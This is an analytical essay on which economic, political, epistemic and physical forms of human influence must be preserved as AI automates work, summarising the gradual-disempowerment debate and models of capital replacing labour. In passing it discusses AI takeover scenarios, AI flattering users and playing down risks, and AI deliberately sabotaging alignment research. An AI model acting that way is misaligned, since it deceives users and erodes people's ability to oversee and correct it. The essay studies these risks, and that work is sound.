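# Which Kinds of Influence People Must Keep as AI Takes Over Work and Decisions

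## What influence means and its four kinds

People influence their societies by working, buying, owning, voting, arguing, teaching, fighting and refusing to fight. Most of these activities give people influence because others need them to take part. AI systems have begun to change that. As of autumn 2026, they write software, prove theorems and work as agents, choosing the steps of a long task, using other programs and continuing without a person approving each step. These abilities alone don't give AI influence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system can excel at mathematics or software engineering and still change little outside the setting where people use it, and that its effects depend on its interfaces, its permissions and who supervises it. But people grant those permissions, and if they keep granting them until AI does most work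 and makes most decisions, they will give up some of their own influence, some of which may be safe to lose.

A retired woman who does no paid work may still own savings, vote, read what she likes, and have police protection. If she loses her savings, she becomes poorer, but in a country with a public pension she does not starve. Her livelihood then depends on political decisions. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, lists pensions among the ways the modern state directly provides most people's subsistence, and he adds that redistribution especially protects the economically inactive.

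If she loses her vote instead, nothing changes the next morning, since one vote in millions rarely decides anything. But if all pensioners lost the vote, politicians could set both the pension and the tax on savings without having to face them at an election. A modern state can assess and tax wealth at source without the owner's consent, which, according to Mann, no state before about 1850 could do. If she loses the freedom to read, she still has her money and her vote, but whoever chooses what she reads strongly influences how she uses both. Without the police, she keeps only the savings she can defend against a stronger neighbour.

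She relies on police she does not control, for protection that law and public budgets provide and that she could not secure by force. Nobody needs her labour either, so in that respect she already lives as most people would under full automation, when machines can do every economically valuable task at least as cheaply as people. She still lives well, but the people around her work, pay taxes and staff the police. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Her comfort is therefore weak evidence about a world in which nobody's work is needed.

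### Having influence and being able to use it

Influence, in the broad sense used here, is the ability of a person or group to change what happens, by any means. It has four kinds. Economic influence comes from doing work others need, owning assets, or spending money. Political influence is the ability to affect binding collective decisions through votes, office, law or organised pressure. Epistemic influence is the ability to form one's own well-founded beliefs and values and to shape what others believe. It includes influence over culture. Physical influence is the ability to use, withhold or resist force, and to operate or switch off the machines a society depends on.

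Each kind of influence can exist only on paper, because rules can grant a person formal influence without effective influence, which is the ability to bring about an outcome. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models this gap in an economy of landowning elites and workers, where the decision at stake is whether to obtain labour through a competitive market or through repression. A move to democracy gives the workers formal (de jure) power, but it also gives the landowners a reason to invest more in effective (de facto) power. The working-paper version gives lobbying and paramilitary forces as examples of such investment. The landowners may win back some or all of what they lost in the change of regime. One possible result is "captured democracy", in which elections continue but economic institutions still favour the elite.

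Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the mechanism with the US South, Latin America and Liberia. Their model and examples show that such an outcome is possible but give little evidence of how common it is. Formal rights can still matter. In a version of the model where democracy limits what the elite can do with its de facto power, a country's chance of being democratic in the future depends on whether it is democratic today.

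The landowners in this model practice conversion, which means using one kind of influence to obtain another, as when someone buys political access. Workers may have leverage, which is influence that a group has because others would lose something if it stopped cooperating. Train drivers have a great deal of leverage. The retired woman has none through work, and only a little as a customer and as part of a bloc of voters whom politicians would rather not offend.

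Organisations can convert one kind of influence into another more freely than ordinary people can. Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, which applies Michael Mann's sociology to the United States, holds that any kind of organisational power can become any other, and compares power to energy in physics, which has no single basic form. Domhoff is writing about organisations such as churches, armies and business classes. A church can raise an army, but a pensioner cannot turn her savings into a seat in the cabinet, and a group that no longer has anything others want cannot make any such conversion.

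### Mann's four sources of power

The four kinds follow, with some changes, the scheme in *The Sources of Social Power*, a four-volume history of power by the historical sociologist Mann. He defines power as the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not do, and traces it to four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological power comes from the human need for ultimate meaning, shared norms and values, and common ritual and aesthetic practice. Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature produces.

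Mann explained the other two kinds, political and military power, most clearly in *Interview with Michael Mann* (2013). He describes political power as institutionalised power relations over a territory, backed by coercion that is mostly non-lethal, routine and rule-governed. Military power is lethal violence meant to terrify, wound and kill, with few or no rules. *The rule of war*, a response on the website Geographical Imaginations, argues that this distinction is too sharp, since modern armies are large bureaucracies and lawyers are involved in much of what they do.

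Most social theory recognizes only three sources of power and treats armed force as part of the state. Mann told Adereth, in *An interview with Michael Mann* (2022), that his involvement in the campaign for nuclear disarmament persuaded him to add military power as a fourth. Schroeder, in *Introduction*, an overview of Mann's work and its critics, calls the separation of military from political power contentious. Domhoff gives four historical reasons for separating them. The earliest states had little or no military capability. Most states in history did not control all the armed forces on the territory they claimed. Some armies made conquests without any state directing them. And even an army that officially obeys the state usually stands apart from the state's other institutions, which is why generals can overthrow governments. That last reason matters most for AI, because citizens' votes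 influence the soldiers, or the machines that replace them, only while the chain of command holds.

| Kind of influence | Nearest source in Mann | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Economic power | Mann studies classes, firms and markets; economic influence includes one person's wages, savings and spending |
| Political | Political power | Mann writes mostly about states and the people who run them; political influence includes votes and pressure from outside |
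| Epistemic | Ideological power | Epistemic influence includes knowledge and sound judgement, which Mann keeps apart from ideology |
| Physical | Military power | Physical influence includes control of power grids, data centres and other machines, with or without violence |

The fit is loosest in the last two rows. Culture counts as epistemic influence, which is close to Mann's own usage. His *Globalization and September 11* uses the term "ideological (or cultural, if you prefer)". Knowledge is harder to place. For Mann, ideologies fill the gaps where people cannot be certain, so science is not one of them. He grants that science has enormously increased what people can do together, but he thinks it gives scientists very little power over anyone else, because they put their results, such as nuclear power, at the service of those who hold the other sources of power. Epistemic influence has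 to cover both the ability to know and the ability to persuade, since a person who loses the first can hardly judge what to do with a vote.

Control of machines that a city depends on is a kind of physical influence, because it works directly on what happens, whatever the law says about who should have it. An engineer who can shut down a power station can stop a city without a weapon. If the engineer has that control because nobody else can run the station, it is economic leverage too. Mann's term "infrastructural power" refers to a form of political power instead. It is a state's capacity to reach into everyday life and carry out its decisions across its whole territory, through records, taxes, officials and roads. He contrasts it with despotic power, the range of things a ruling elite can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Western democracies have much infrastructural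 power and little despotic power, while the engineer has neither.

A further difference affects all four rows. In *The sources of social power revisited* (Mann 2006), the sources are real networks of people, and Mann says outright that he does not focus on resources that individuals hold. Schroeder concludes that an ideology outside any network or organisation "can't do anything", and extends the point to the other sources. The retired woman's four possessions look weaker on this view. Her vote depends on parties and election officials, and her savings depend on banks and courts. A list of what each person owns or may do can stay the same for years while the organisations that make those possessions and rights effective disappear.

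### Why Mann thought the sources partly independent

Asking which kinds of influence to keep makes little sense unless they are distinct, rather than all reducing to one, such as wealth. Mann argues that they are distinct because they are organised differently and, above all, because their organisations differ in how far they reach. Economic groups spread across borders, wherever there is profit. General Motors, he wrote in 1984, rules the assembly of cars and part of the life chances of its employees, stockholders and customers, but not the territory around Detroit. Ideologies spread even more diffusely, through whatever channels people use to communicate. Armies can control daily behaviour only near their troops and supply lines, but they can compel tribute or outward submission much further away by threatening a punitive expedition. Britain's expedition to the Falklands could defeat the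 Argentine regime, and could do so again, but in Mann's view it could not give the islands a political future.

States differ from all of these because they have a centre and make binding rules over a bounded territory. Mann argues that this gives them a modest independence. A capitalist class, a church or an army may set up a state and keep watch on it, but cannot do the state's job without reorganising itself into something like a state. Once it has handed the job over, it finds the state harder to control. Mann calls this autonomy only partial and, in many particular cases, "rather small".

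He also denies that techniques of power naturally belong to anyone. Writing began as a form of accounting in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamia, and for a long time it strengthened despotic states. Once the alphabet and parchment made it simple, traders, village priests and small city-states took it up, and their power came to rival that of the empires. The reverse happened in the Soviet Union, where the state took over methods of communication, surveillance and accountancy that resembled those of capitalist firms. These examples suggest that we can't tell whom AI will strengthen just from knowing that it is a powerful technique.

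Mann has not been consistent about how independent the sources are. In 2006 he gave them some causal autonomy but denied that they had "logics of development", because they are too closely entwined. In 2022 he told Adereth that each has its own logic of development, though they interact in ways nobody can predict. Mann (2012), in *Globalizations*, calls the sources ideal types that never exist in pure form. Even if the sources are independent in general, one can dominate in a particular place. Domhoff, who accepts the whole scheme, concludes that the economic network predominates in the United States.

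All of this evidence comes from societies in which people staffed every network. The clerk, the soldier, the priest and the factory hand were different people with different interests, which surely caused some of the friction between the sources. If a few AI models did the work of all four, the networks might keep their separate names and reach but lose much of their independence. Mann's history contains no such case, so it cannot settle whether this would happen. Sienicki and Sienicki raise a related worry that failures can become correlated where essential institutions rely on shared models and infrastructure.

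### Three questions about each kind

Partial independence means that a person can lose one kind of influence and keep the rest, at least for a time. Whether the loss is a safe one depends on three things:

1. What happened to people who lost it but kept the others?
2. Could they rebuild it from the others?
3. Could something else do its job?

We can answer the first question from history, but only after a delay. The pensioners without votes may notice nothing for ten years and then lose their pensions in a single budget, so ten years without harm is weak evidence that they are safe. The second question, about conversion, depends on whether people can still bargain with the kinds of influence they have left. Landowners who lose an election still have land to bargain with, and workers who lose the right to vote can strike, but only while someone needs their work.

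The police protect the retired woman in a way her own strength could not, and a constitution, a court or a well-designed AI system might do the same for people who had lost much more. But such a substitute lasts only as long as whoever provides it has a reason to continue. Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise by the stronger side is not credible if that side can later break it without punishment. Philosophers who defend an ideal they call non-domination also argue that depending on another's goodwill is a harm even if the goodwill never fails.

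### Humanity's influence and its distribution

The answers may differ for humanity as a whole and for most individual people. Mann separates collective power, which people gain by cooperating, from distributive power, which some people hold over others. Collective power grew enormously in the twentieth century. Mann points out that between 1900 and 2010 the world's population roughly quadrupled, to nearly 7 billion, while life expectancy and the literacy rate both doubled. But capitalism, as he defines it, gives a few people private ownership of most economic resources and leaves most workers in control of only their own skills. If machines made those skills worthless, workers would lose their economic power and owners would keep theirs, even though humanity as a whole might have more power than ever.

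Now suppose that a thousand people own all the aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what the people it serves intend, and that it serves only its owners. Humans then still control everything, but only the owners have any of that control. The retired woman might still receive her pension. This would be relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence falls while they stay well off. If the owners stopped paying and she could no longer meet her basic needs, the disempowerment would be absolute. A strong state makes either outcome easier to impose. Mann thought that as infrastructural power grows, despotic power over individuals and perhaps over marginal groups becomes more likely, even where the state remains weak against dominant groups.

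Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, define the worst case, permanent human disempowerment, as humanity permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. People may still survive, and even prosper. Because both losses are necessary, dependence on machines is not enough to qualify, and neither is a temporary handover of decisions. Meaningful influence requires that people can, through suitable institutions, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. It does not require anyone to supervise every action or understand every component. One way to lose it is gradual delegation, in which each step is reasonable but together the steps weaken the institutions through which people could object. People could then keep formal authority after losing effective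 influence.

They use two quantities to keep the present state apart from the outlook. H<sub>agency</sub>(t), on a scale from 0 to 1, stands for how much effective influence people have at time t. Q<sub>agency</sub> is the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence, given that some specified hazardous process F is under way:

Q<sub>agency</sub> = P(no permanent loss of agency | F)

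A low H means that people have little influence now but may recover it, while a low Q means that permanent loss is likely but may not have happened yet. Sienicki and Sienicki attach no numbers to either. An argument about H or Q alone cannot establish that a loss is permanent. That requires showing why people no longer have any realistic way to regain their influence.

They also leave open how influence is distributed among people, and they say that deciding whether a loss of agency is existential involves moral judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. For example, if the thousand owners' influence counts as humanity's, their world falls outside the definition, even though almost everyone in it has lost all influence and every means of getting it back.

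## The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

A government that taxes wages and recruits soldiers has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, even if nobody in office cares about them. A company that needs skilled staff has a reason to pay them well. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors start from this observation and conclude that once AI can do the work instead, people could permanently lose influence over their own societies, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Their later conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, attributes the loss to machines that outcompete people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship.

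### The six claims

The authors call an institution aligned when it tends to produce what people want. This extends to markets and governments a word that usually describes AI systems. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems respond to what people do, and at present they broadly give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep these systems aligned. People control them explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which aligns them implicitly, without anyone having to try.
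3. If AI replaces human labour and thought, both safeguards weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme case they cannot keep themselves alive. The authors count this as an existential catastrophe.

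The argument depends mainly on the distinction between explicit control and implicit alignment, but the two overlap. A strike is explicit control because workers choose to do it, but it works only because the employer can't run the business without them. A boycott works only if the firm needs the boycotters' money. Once the dependence ends, people still have the formal right to strike or boycott, but using it has no effect. Voting is harder to classify. An election binds a government because officials, judges and soldiers accept the result, and it is unclear whether they would still accept it if the state no longer needed its voters for anything else.

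David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of the paper, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks people have never had much control over their governments, even in the West. Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three hundred years, he said, because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best recipe for growth.

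North Korea, his own example of a state beyond its people's control, counts against the simple form of his claim. Its rulers need farmers, miners and soldiers but treat them terribly, and slaveholders also mistreated the slaves they needed. Being needed protects people only where treating them well gets more out of them than coercion does, which is probably more true of engineers than of miners. If so, the protection could fail well before full automation, as soon as AI takes over the kinds of work that people do badly when coerced.

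### Economy, culture and state

Economists' standard reply to fears of permanent unemployment is that even someone who is worse than a machine at everything can profitably do whatever they are least bad at, because the machine's time is better used elsewhere. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks transaction costs will make it fail in practice. Hiring, supervising and correcting a person takes effort, and at some point their work will be worth less than that effort. Few firms would want a 12-year-old employee at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that by then firms will have rebuilt their factories and offices around machines, so a person in the process would slow everything down.

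Along with their wages, people would lose the positions that let them influence what firms and hospitals do. Investors who expect better returns from machines will stop paying to train people, and managers who prefer human colleagues will find that preference hard to defend. Once machines perform surgery more safely than surgeons do, a hospital that puts a surgeon in charge looks reckless.

The cultural part of the argument is mainly Kulveit's. Beliefs and customs spread by copying, and for most of history, groups whose customs made them weak or sterile tended to disappear. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected both sex and violence. Wealth and a shared global culture have already weakened this selection. AI would weaken it further, because a society whose machines do all the work can adopt customs that ruin its people without becoming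 less productive. Machines would also write much of what people read, and would pass ideas to each other with no person involved.

Online clickbait shows on a small scale why obedient AI would not solve this. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and its creators know it is poor, but anyone who makes something better loses the audience. If every creator had an AI that did exactly what its user intended, the market would still reward clickbait, and creators would produce it faster.

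The state has depended on its people for revenue and staff. If it can tax AI companies and run its ministries with AI, it no longer needs their earnings or their cooperation. Duvenaud expects the remaining relationship to deteriorate. People who live on a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, can get richer only by persuading the government to pay their group more, so many of them would become full-time activists. A government that left them real power would keep changing course in response to their campaigns while rival states grew. It would therefore have a motive to exclude them from power even if it wished them well. This part of the argument is speculative. Pensioners already live largely on payments that they defend by voting, and they have not made rich democracies ungovernable, though they are a minority and other people's work pays for them.

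### From one firm's decision to a change in the law

An invented case shows how losses in one area could cause losses in another. An insurer employs 2,000 people to assess claims, in a country whose law requires a person to review every refusal. Two rivals hand everything except that final review to AI and cut their premiums. The insurer's managers like their staff, but the company is losing customers, so they do the same and lay off 1,800 assessors.

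The assessors' union loses most of its members, and with them its income and its power to strike. The treasury collects less income tax from assessors and more corporate tax from insurers and their AI supplier, so ministers give those companies closer attention. Customers get used to decisions within seconds. Newspapers run stories about reviewers who kept families waiting for weeks, some written by AI from the insurers' press releases. When the insurers ask parliament to drop the review requirement, the officials who examine the request use AI to summarise the evidence, most of which came from insurers. Parliament repeals the rule. The last 200 reviewers leave, and the banks ask parliament to repeal the similar rule that applies to them.

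Everyone in this scenario behaves reasonably by their own standards, and the AI does what its owners want. Everyone also keeps the vote, so the assessors could have backed a party that promised to keep the rule. The scenario therefore works only if there were too few assessors, the stories about slow reviewers had persuaded them too, or no party made that promise. The economic links in the scenario are the strongest, because firms clearly do copy rivals who undercut them. The link from tax revenue to legislation is an assumption about how politicians behave, and we can't determine its strength by logic alone.

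### How bad the loss could get

Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors describe what relative and absolute disempowerment might look like. In the relative case, people can buy luxuries but have no real part in economic decisions and live under laws and institutions too complicated for them to understand. In the absolute case, people struggle to afford food even though the economy is booming, because activities run by AI can pay more for the land and energy needed to produce it.

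*Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Douglas 2025) lists the common objection that total wealth will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. If people's share fell from all of the economy to 1 per cent, and the economy grew a thousandfold, people would be ten times as rich as before. That is a good answer to fears of absolute disempowerment, provided that the price of necessities does not rise as fast as people's wealth. But it would not restore people's influence, because whoever controls the other 99 per cent could outbid them for anything scarce, including a politician's attention.

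### The proposed remedies

*Gradual Disempowerment* first proposes measuring trends such as labour's share of income and how much legal and cultural work AI does. It then considers limits on AI: mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for people to stay involved. It also proposes strengthening people's own influence through faster, more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. Finally, it calls for research into how whole societies stay aligned with the people in them, which it describes as a neglected field.

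A country or firm that limits AI on its own falls behind those that don't, so the limits run into the same problem they are supposed to solve. Douglas thinks red tape is "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". He would also like developers to build AI that makes people more productive rather than replacing them, and suggests benchmarks that score how well a person and a model work together. One commenter answered that full automation would arrive soon afterwards anyway. Douglas agreed that it probably would, but defended the delay because the period in which people with AI outperform AI alone is an especially good time to prepare.

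Douglas thinks stronger democracy might not be enough to protect people's influence. Institutions shape what people want and vote for, and people sometimes vote against their own long-term interests. If every citizen gained more power but these pressures remained, citizens might vote their influence away. He hopes for what he calls a "friendly Leviathan", a state that is neither too strong nor absent and whose citizens want the constitution they have. He admits that nobody yet knows how to describe such a state precisely or build it.

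### *The Intelligence Curse*

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a narrower argument about the incentives of people who already hold power. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some states that depend on oil revenue to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine expect the same of governments and companies that depend on revenue from AI. If a state's income no longer depends on what its people can do, schools, hospitals and honest courts become expenses with no return. Drago and Laine also expect firms to automate from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards, first by ceasing to hire juniors and eventually by replacing managers, so that young people lose access to entry-level jobs before firms announce mass layoffs.

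This version needs fewer assumptions. It requires no theory of how culture evolves, and it applies even if AI perfectly obeys its owners. Its prediction is also narrower, because rulers and owners keep their influence while everyone else loses theirs. Drago and Laine propose using defensive technology to avert AI catastrophes, so that governments have less excuse to centralise AI. They also propose spreading AI widely enough that people stay economically useful, and making institutions more democratic. By their own reasoning, rulers who no longer needed anyone would have little reason to keep democratic reforms, so people would have to win those reforms while they still have something to withhold, and make them hard to undo.

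### Whether everyone would lose, or only most people

Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI could enable coups, accepts much of this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he agrees that states will have less reason to look after citizens whose labour has no value, and he thinks the point about culture escaping its old constraints is a good one. But he doubts that all humans would lose power. He finds the story convincing only in versions where AI fails to serve the people it works for or a small number of people end up in control. In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that scenarios in which AI is technically aligned and everyone still loses are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

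He argues that the income workers lose will go to the human owners of capital, whose spending will then steer culture. He also expects the people formally in charge of the state to stay in charge. He asks how, in practice, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of a few AI companies would lose control. They could consult truthful and very capable AI advisers. They are few enough to negotiate, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

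Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit, replying to Davidson, said he uses the word in a modest sense, where the AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without going badly wrong. He would agree that the problem disappears if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson answered that even in the modest sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

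Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would fight. If it serves the institution, officials come to approve whatever the system prepares, and nobody in particular is in control. He compared this to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs in Britain, which grew out of offices that collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. The present king has neither power, though the agency's name still refers to him. Davidson asked why officials would not notice what was happening and change the AI's goals.

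Another commenter objected that English kings gave way only after civil war, an execution and the threat of more violence, which hardly resembles a quiet drift. Duvenaud also cites the kings, along with the aristocracy. In an interview summarized by Wiblin, he says that English aristocrats had land and political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth from the Industrial Revolution. Both examples show that people can keep their property and offices after losing the influence that went with them. But in both cases it was other people who gained, so the examples fit Davidson's forecast at least as well as Kulveit's.

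On culture, the two sides disagree about where preferences come from. Davidson expects people to see that those who consume harmful material do badly, and to copy those who flourish. Kulveit thinks this treats tastes as given, when culture largely forms them, so whoever produces most of the culture also decides what customers want. He said that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, with hardly any money, influence right-wing debate in the United States and even what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that people would own the AI that produces culture. A reply on Kulveit's behalf was that people already run clickbait farms for profit, and that the AI's owners might be shareholders of a company competing to make the most irresistible spam.

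The hardest case for Davidson is one in which nobody makes a mistake. In the same discussion, another author described a leader who accepts a bargain: a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the AI takes over and does as it likes. If some leaders accept, the rest must do the same or fall behind. Leaders who would prefer to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Firms might also know how to align their AI with their users' interests but choose not to, because the safer system performs worse. Davidson would classify that last case as misalignment, which is fair, but solving the technical problem would not be enough to prevent it.

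Douglas warns against attributing everything to this kind of competition. Coalition-building, vote-buying and flattery would continue even under a single world government, and some technologies, such as certain drugs, lead people to harm themselves without giving anyone a competitive advantage. An agreement among a few leaders to stop racing would not remove these pressures.

Davidson then tried to write the strongest version of the argument himself. His scenario has about twenty leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. Most customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks. Truthful AI is for sale, but its warnings sound like attacks from a rival political camp. More people come to believe that AI deserves to succeed humanity, because this belief excuses what companies and governments are already doing. Davidson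 found this more persuasive than he had expected. He still thought a collapse on that scale unlikely, partly because AI companies' own employees have good reason to want truthful models and could run them internally.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for decades, because it could spend years on alignment research at far more than human speed. If it is good enough to make progress, each generation will help to improve the next, and if it deliberately sabotages the work, the danger is the familiar one of AI that seeks power. He allows that slight misalignment might persist if alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable.

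How much this matters depends on whose influence one counts. If Davidson is right, a few thousand people keep control of the world and several billion lose it. That may be better for humanity's long-term prospects than universal disempowerment. It makes little difference to the retired woman with savings and a vote, and Davidson, Kulveit and Drago largely agree about her situation.

### Whether people could respond in time

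Davidson thinks most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because the disempowerment will unfold visibly over years, whereas a coup or a takeover by AI might become obvious only when it is too late to stop. He expects people to understand the problem better than they do now, to have powerful AI to help them, and to want to stop the disempowerment more as it gets worse.

Duvenaud agrees that good AI advice is the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that seeing a problem is enough to prevent it. Plenty of people saw the First World War coming, and it still happened. Companies grow more bureaucratic as they age, even though everyone knows that they do. He also doesn't expect ordinary people to have the best advisers. Everybody wants AI to refuse to help terrorists, but a government could extend that restriction to an effective protest movement while keeping unrestricted models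 for itself.

More importantly, Duvenaud said the most likely course is a gradual loss that lasts until much of the military is automated and people have little connection with the state, followed by something fast, such as a coup. People who planned to respond once the danger was clear would have lost the means to do so during the slow phase. This weakens the case for waiting, but it also brings Duvenaud closer to Davidson, because the decisive event would be a seizure of power. In October 2026, researchers quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* said that the time to prepare was now.

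Waiting is safe as long as people can still reverse course, and an organisation can check whether they can. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend tracking over time how many members of "decisive coalitions" (the groups whose agreement settles a matter) are human. They also want organisations to find out whether they could return decisions to people if necessary, which requires keeping staff who know how to make those decisions. The insurer that dismissed its last 200 reviewers would fail that test within a few years, even if the law still allowed it to return decisions to people.

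### Resistance and conflict

Davidson's critique is mostly about leaders. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers how everyone else responds. He objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* each loss leads only to further losses while the public remains passive. He finds the same fault in a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that people have historically organised against the conditions that new technology created, and that their resistance has changed how the technology spread.

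People's beliefs about AI may matter more here than its measurable effects. Depositors who think a bank is failing can bring it down by withdrawing their money, even if its accounts were sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it whether or not AI was the cause. Jedlička expects one camp to form among people whose jobs depend on the AI industry, perhaps joined by people attached to AI companions, and another among people who have been displaced by AI or resent its hold on their lives. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge because their institutions differ. He would call it a "social singularity" if fear of advanced AI redirected AI development before the technology arrived.

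Jedlička's criticism of the omission is fair. By his account, Kulveit and colleagues touch on revolt only briefly and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. But his examples of resistance are weaker evidence about full automation. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but he admits that the direct effects were often short-lived. American screenwriters could strike over AI in 2023 because studios needed scripts. Organised labour has leverage because employers need it, and full automation would end that need. So Jedlička's objection is strongest for the coming years, while employers still depend on the people who might resist them.

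He concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the people it was aimed at, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out. The argument he attacks also allows for more conflict than he suggests. A year earlier, Duvenaud had predicted a great deal of activism, but he expected it to give governments a reason to take power away from citizens.

### Which influence the others rest on

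Kulveit and his colleagues, like Drago and Laine, think people's other forms of influence depend on the economic influence that comes from work. People can defend their votes and property as long as others need their labour. Davidson starts from ownership and formal office instead. He took the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* to be that people lose economic power first and then everything else, and he argued the reverse, that people will keep their economic power and therefore the rest. He also asked why the economy, culture and the state, which all work tolerably well now, would not keep each other that way. This is a good question because feedback amplifies movement in either direction, so the argument for decline has to identify something that starts it. The main candidate is the end of the need for human labour.

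One of the authors told Davidson that the most worrying version is a different one, which starts with the belief that handing power to AI as fast as possible is a good thing. In this version, people lose epistemic influence first. Davidson conceded that competition could spread such a belief even while people remained rich. *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, a later Future of Life Institute interview, discusses the related question of why aligning AI with humanity might become unpopular. Jedlička also puts epistemic influence first, but he sees it as a source of hope, because people who come to see AI as a threat can organise politically.

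None of them starts from physical influence, although several of their claims depend on it. Owners keep their assets only if someone enforces property law, and governments survive revolts only if someone suppresses them. Kulveit made the point about enforcement in his reply, arguing that once wages are gone, people depend on the state more than they do today, both to protect their investments and to tax AI on their behalf. A reply on his behalf explained that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses the pension might.

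This argument can show that people have a safeguard they rarely notice, and that making each AI loyal to its user would not replace it. Clickbait is enough to prove the second point. But the argument cannot show how strong the safeguard is compared with votes, courts or savings. Duvenaud acknowledges this when he describes AI as strengthening both the harmful incentives and people's ability to coordinate against them, with no way yet to tell which effect will be stronger. Judging the safeguard's strength requires studying what happened when real groups lost one kind of influence and kept others, or working out what would happen in an economy without wages.

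Douglas suggests starting with the institutions that optimists take for granted. He does not expect property rights to hold by default, and he complains that many existing models assume they will. The retired woman's savings could support her better than any job would have if those rights hold, but if they fail, her savings are worth only what the state decides to honour, and she again has to rely on her vote.

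## Economic models of living from ownership when work has no price

Retired people already live partly from what they own. Under full automation, everyone would have to live on what they own or on what owners and governments pay them. Economists can work out some of the consequences without a historical precedent by specifying how well machines replace people, how fast wealth grows and who holds it at the start. Most of their models also assume that owners keep what they own, an assumption that matters at least as much as the equations.

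### Why wages' share of income could approach zero

In these models, capital means everything productive except labour, such as machines, buildings and software. More capital usually makes work more valuable. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025) explain this with hammers in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so owners who keep buying hammers earn less on each one, while workers become scarce relative to hammers and can ask for higher pay. Similarly, if the owners of the only oases in a desert all keep digging until it is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than its quantity rises, and their combined income shrinks.

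Economists measure how easily capital replaces labour with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms increase their use of capital relative to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital. If σ is constant, then

capital income ÷ wage income = c × (K/L)<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>

where K is capital, L is labour and c depends on the technology. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so accumulating capital reduces the owners' share of income. When σ is above 1, accumulation increases it.

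Suppose workers receive two-thirds of income, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold while nothing else changes. If σ is 0.5, the owners' share falls from a third to 0.5 per cent. If σ is 2, the workers' share falls from 67 to 17 per cent, but their wage quadruples because each worker has much more equipment. If capital per worker instead grows ten-thousandfold, with σ still at 2, workers get 2 per cent of income and their wage is 34 times its original level. Wages can therefore rise even as the workers' share of income approaches zero.

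Full automation is harsher, because no employer who cares only about cost will pay a person more than the equivalent machine costs. This limit on wages falls as machines get cheaper. If it falls below the price of food and housing, people can't live on their wages, however large the economy becomes.

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that capital had replaced labour easily for centuries, so that the savings of the rich kept widening inequality. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 77 studies with 2,419 estimates of how easily capital replaces labour (the elasticity of substitution), which supports a low value, at least for the United States. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense only if labour limits production. But they expect Piketty to be right about the future, because robots that need no operators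 will stay useful as they multiply, and the robots' owners will receive a share of income that rises towards 100 per cent. The historical estimates can't test this, since they all come from machines that needed people.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide human work into tasks of different complexity and assume that technology automates ever more complex ones. They describe the transition as a race between automation, which takes tasks away from people, and capital accumulation, which raises the value of the tasks that remain. If task complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are extremely complex, people always have enough work and their wages may rise forever. Under full automation, no tasks are left for people.

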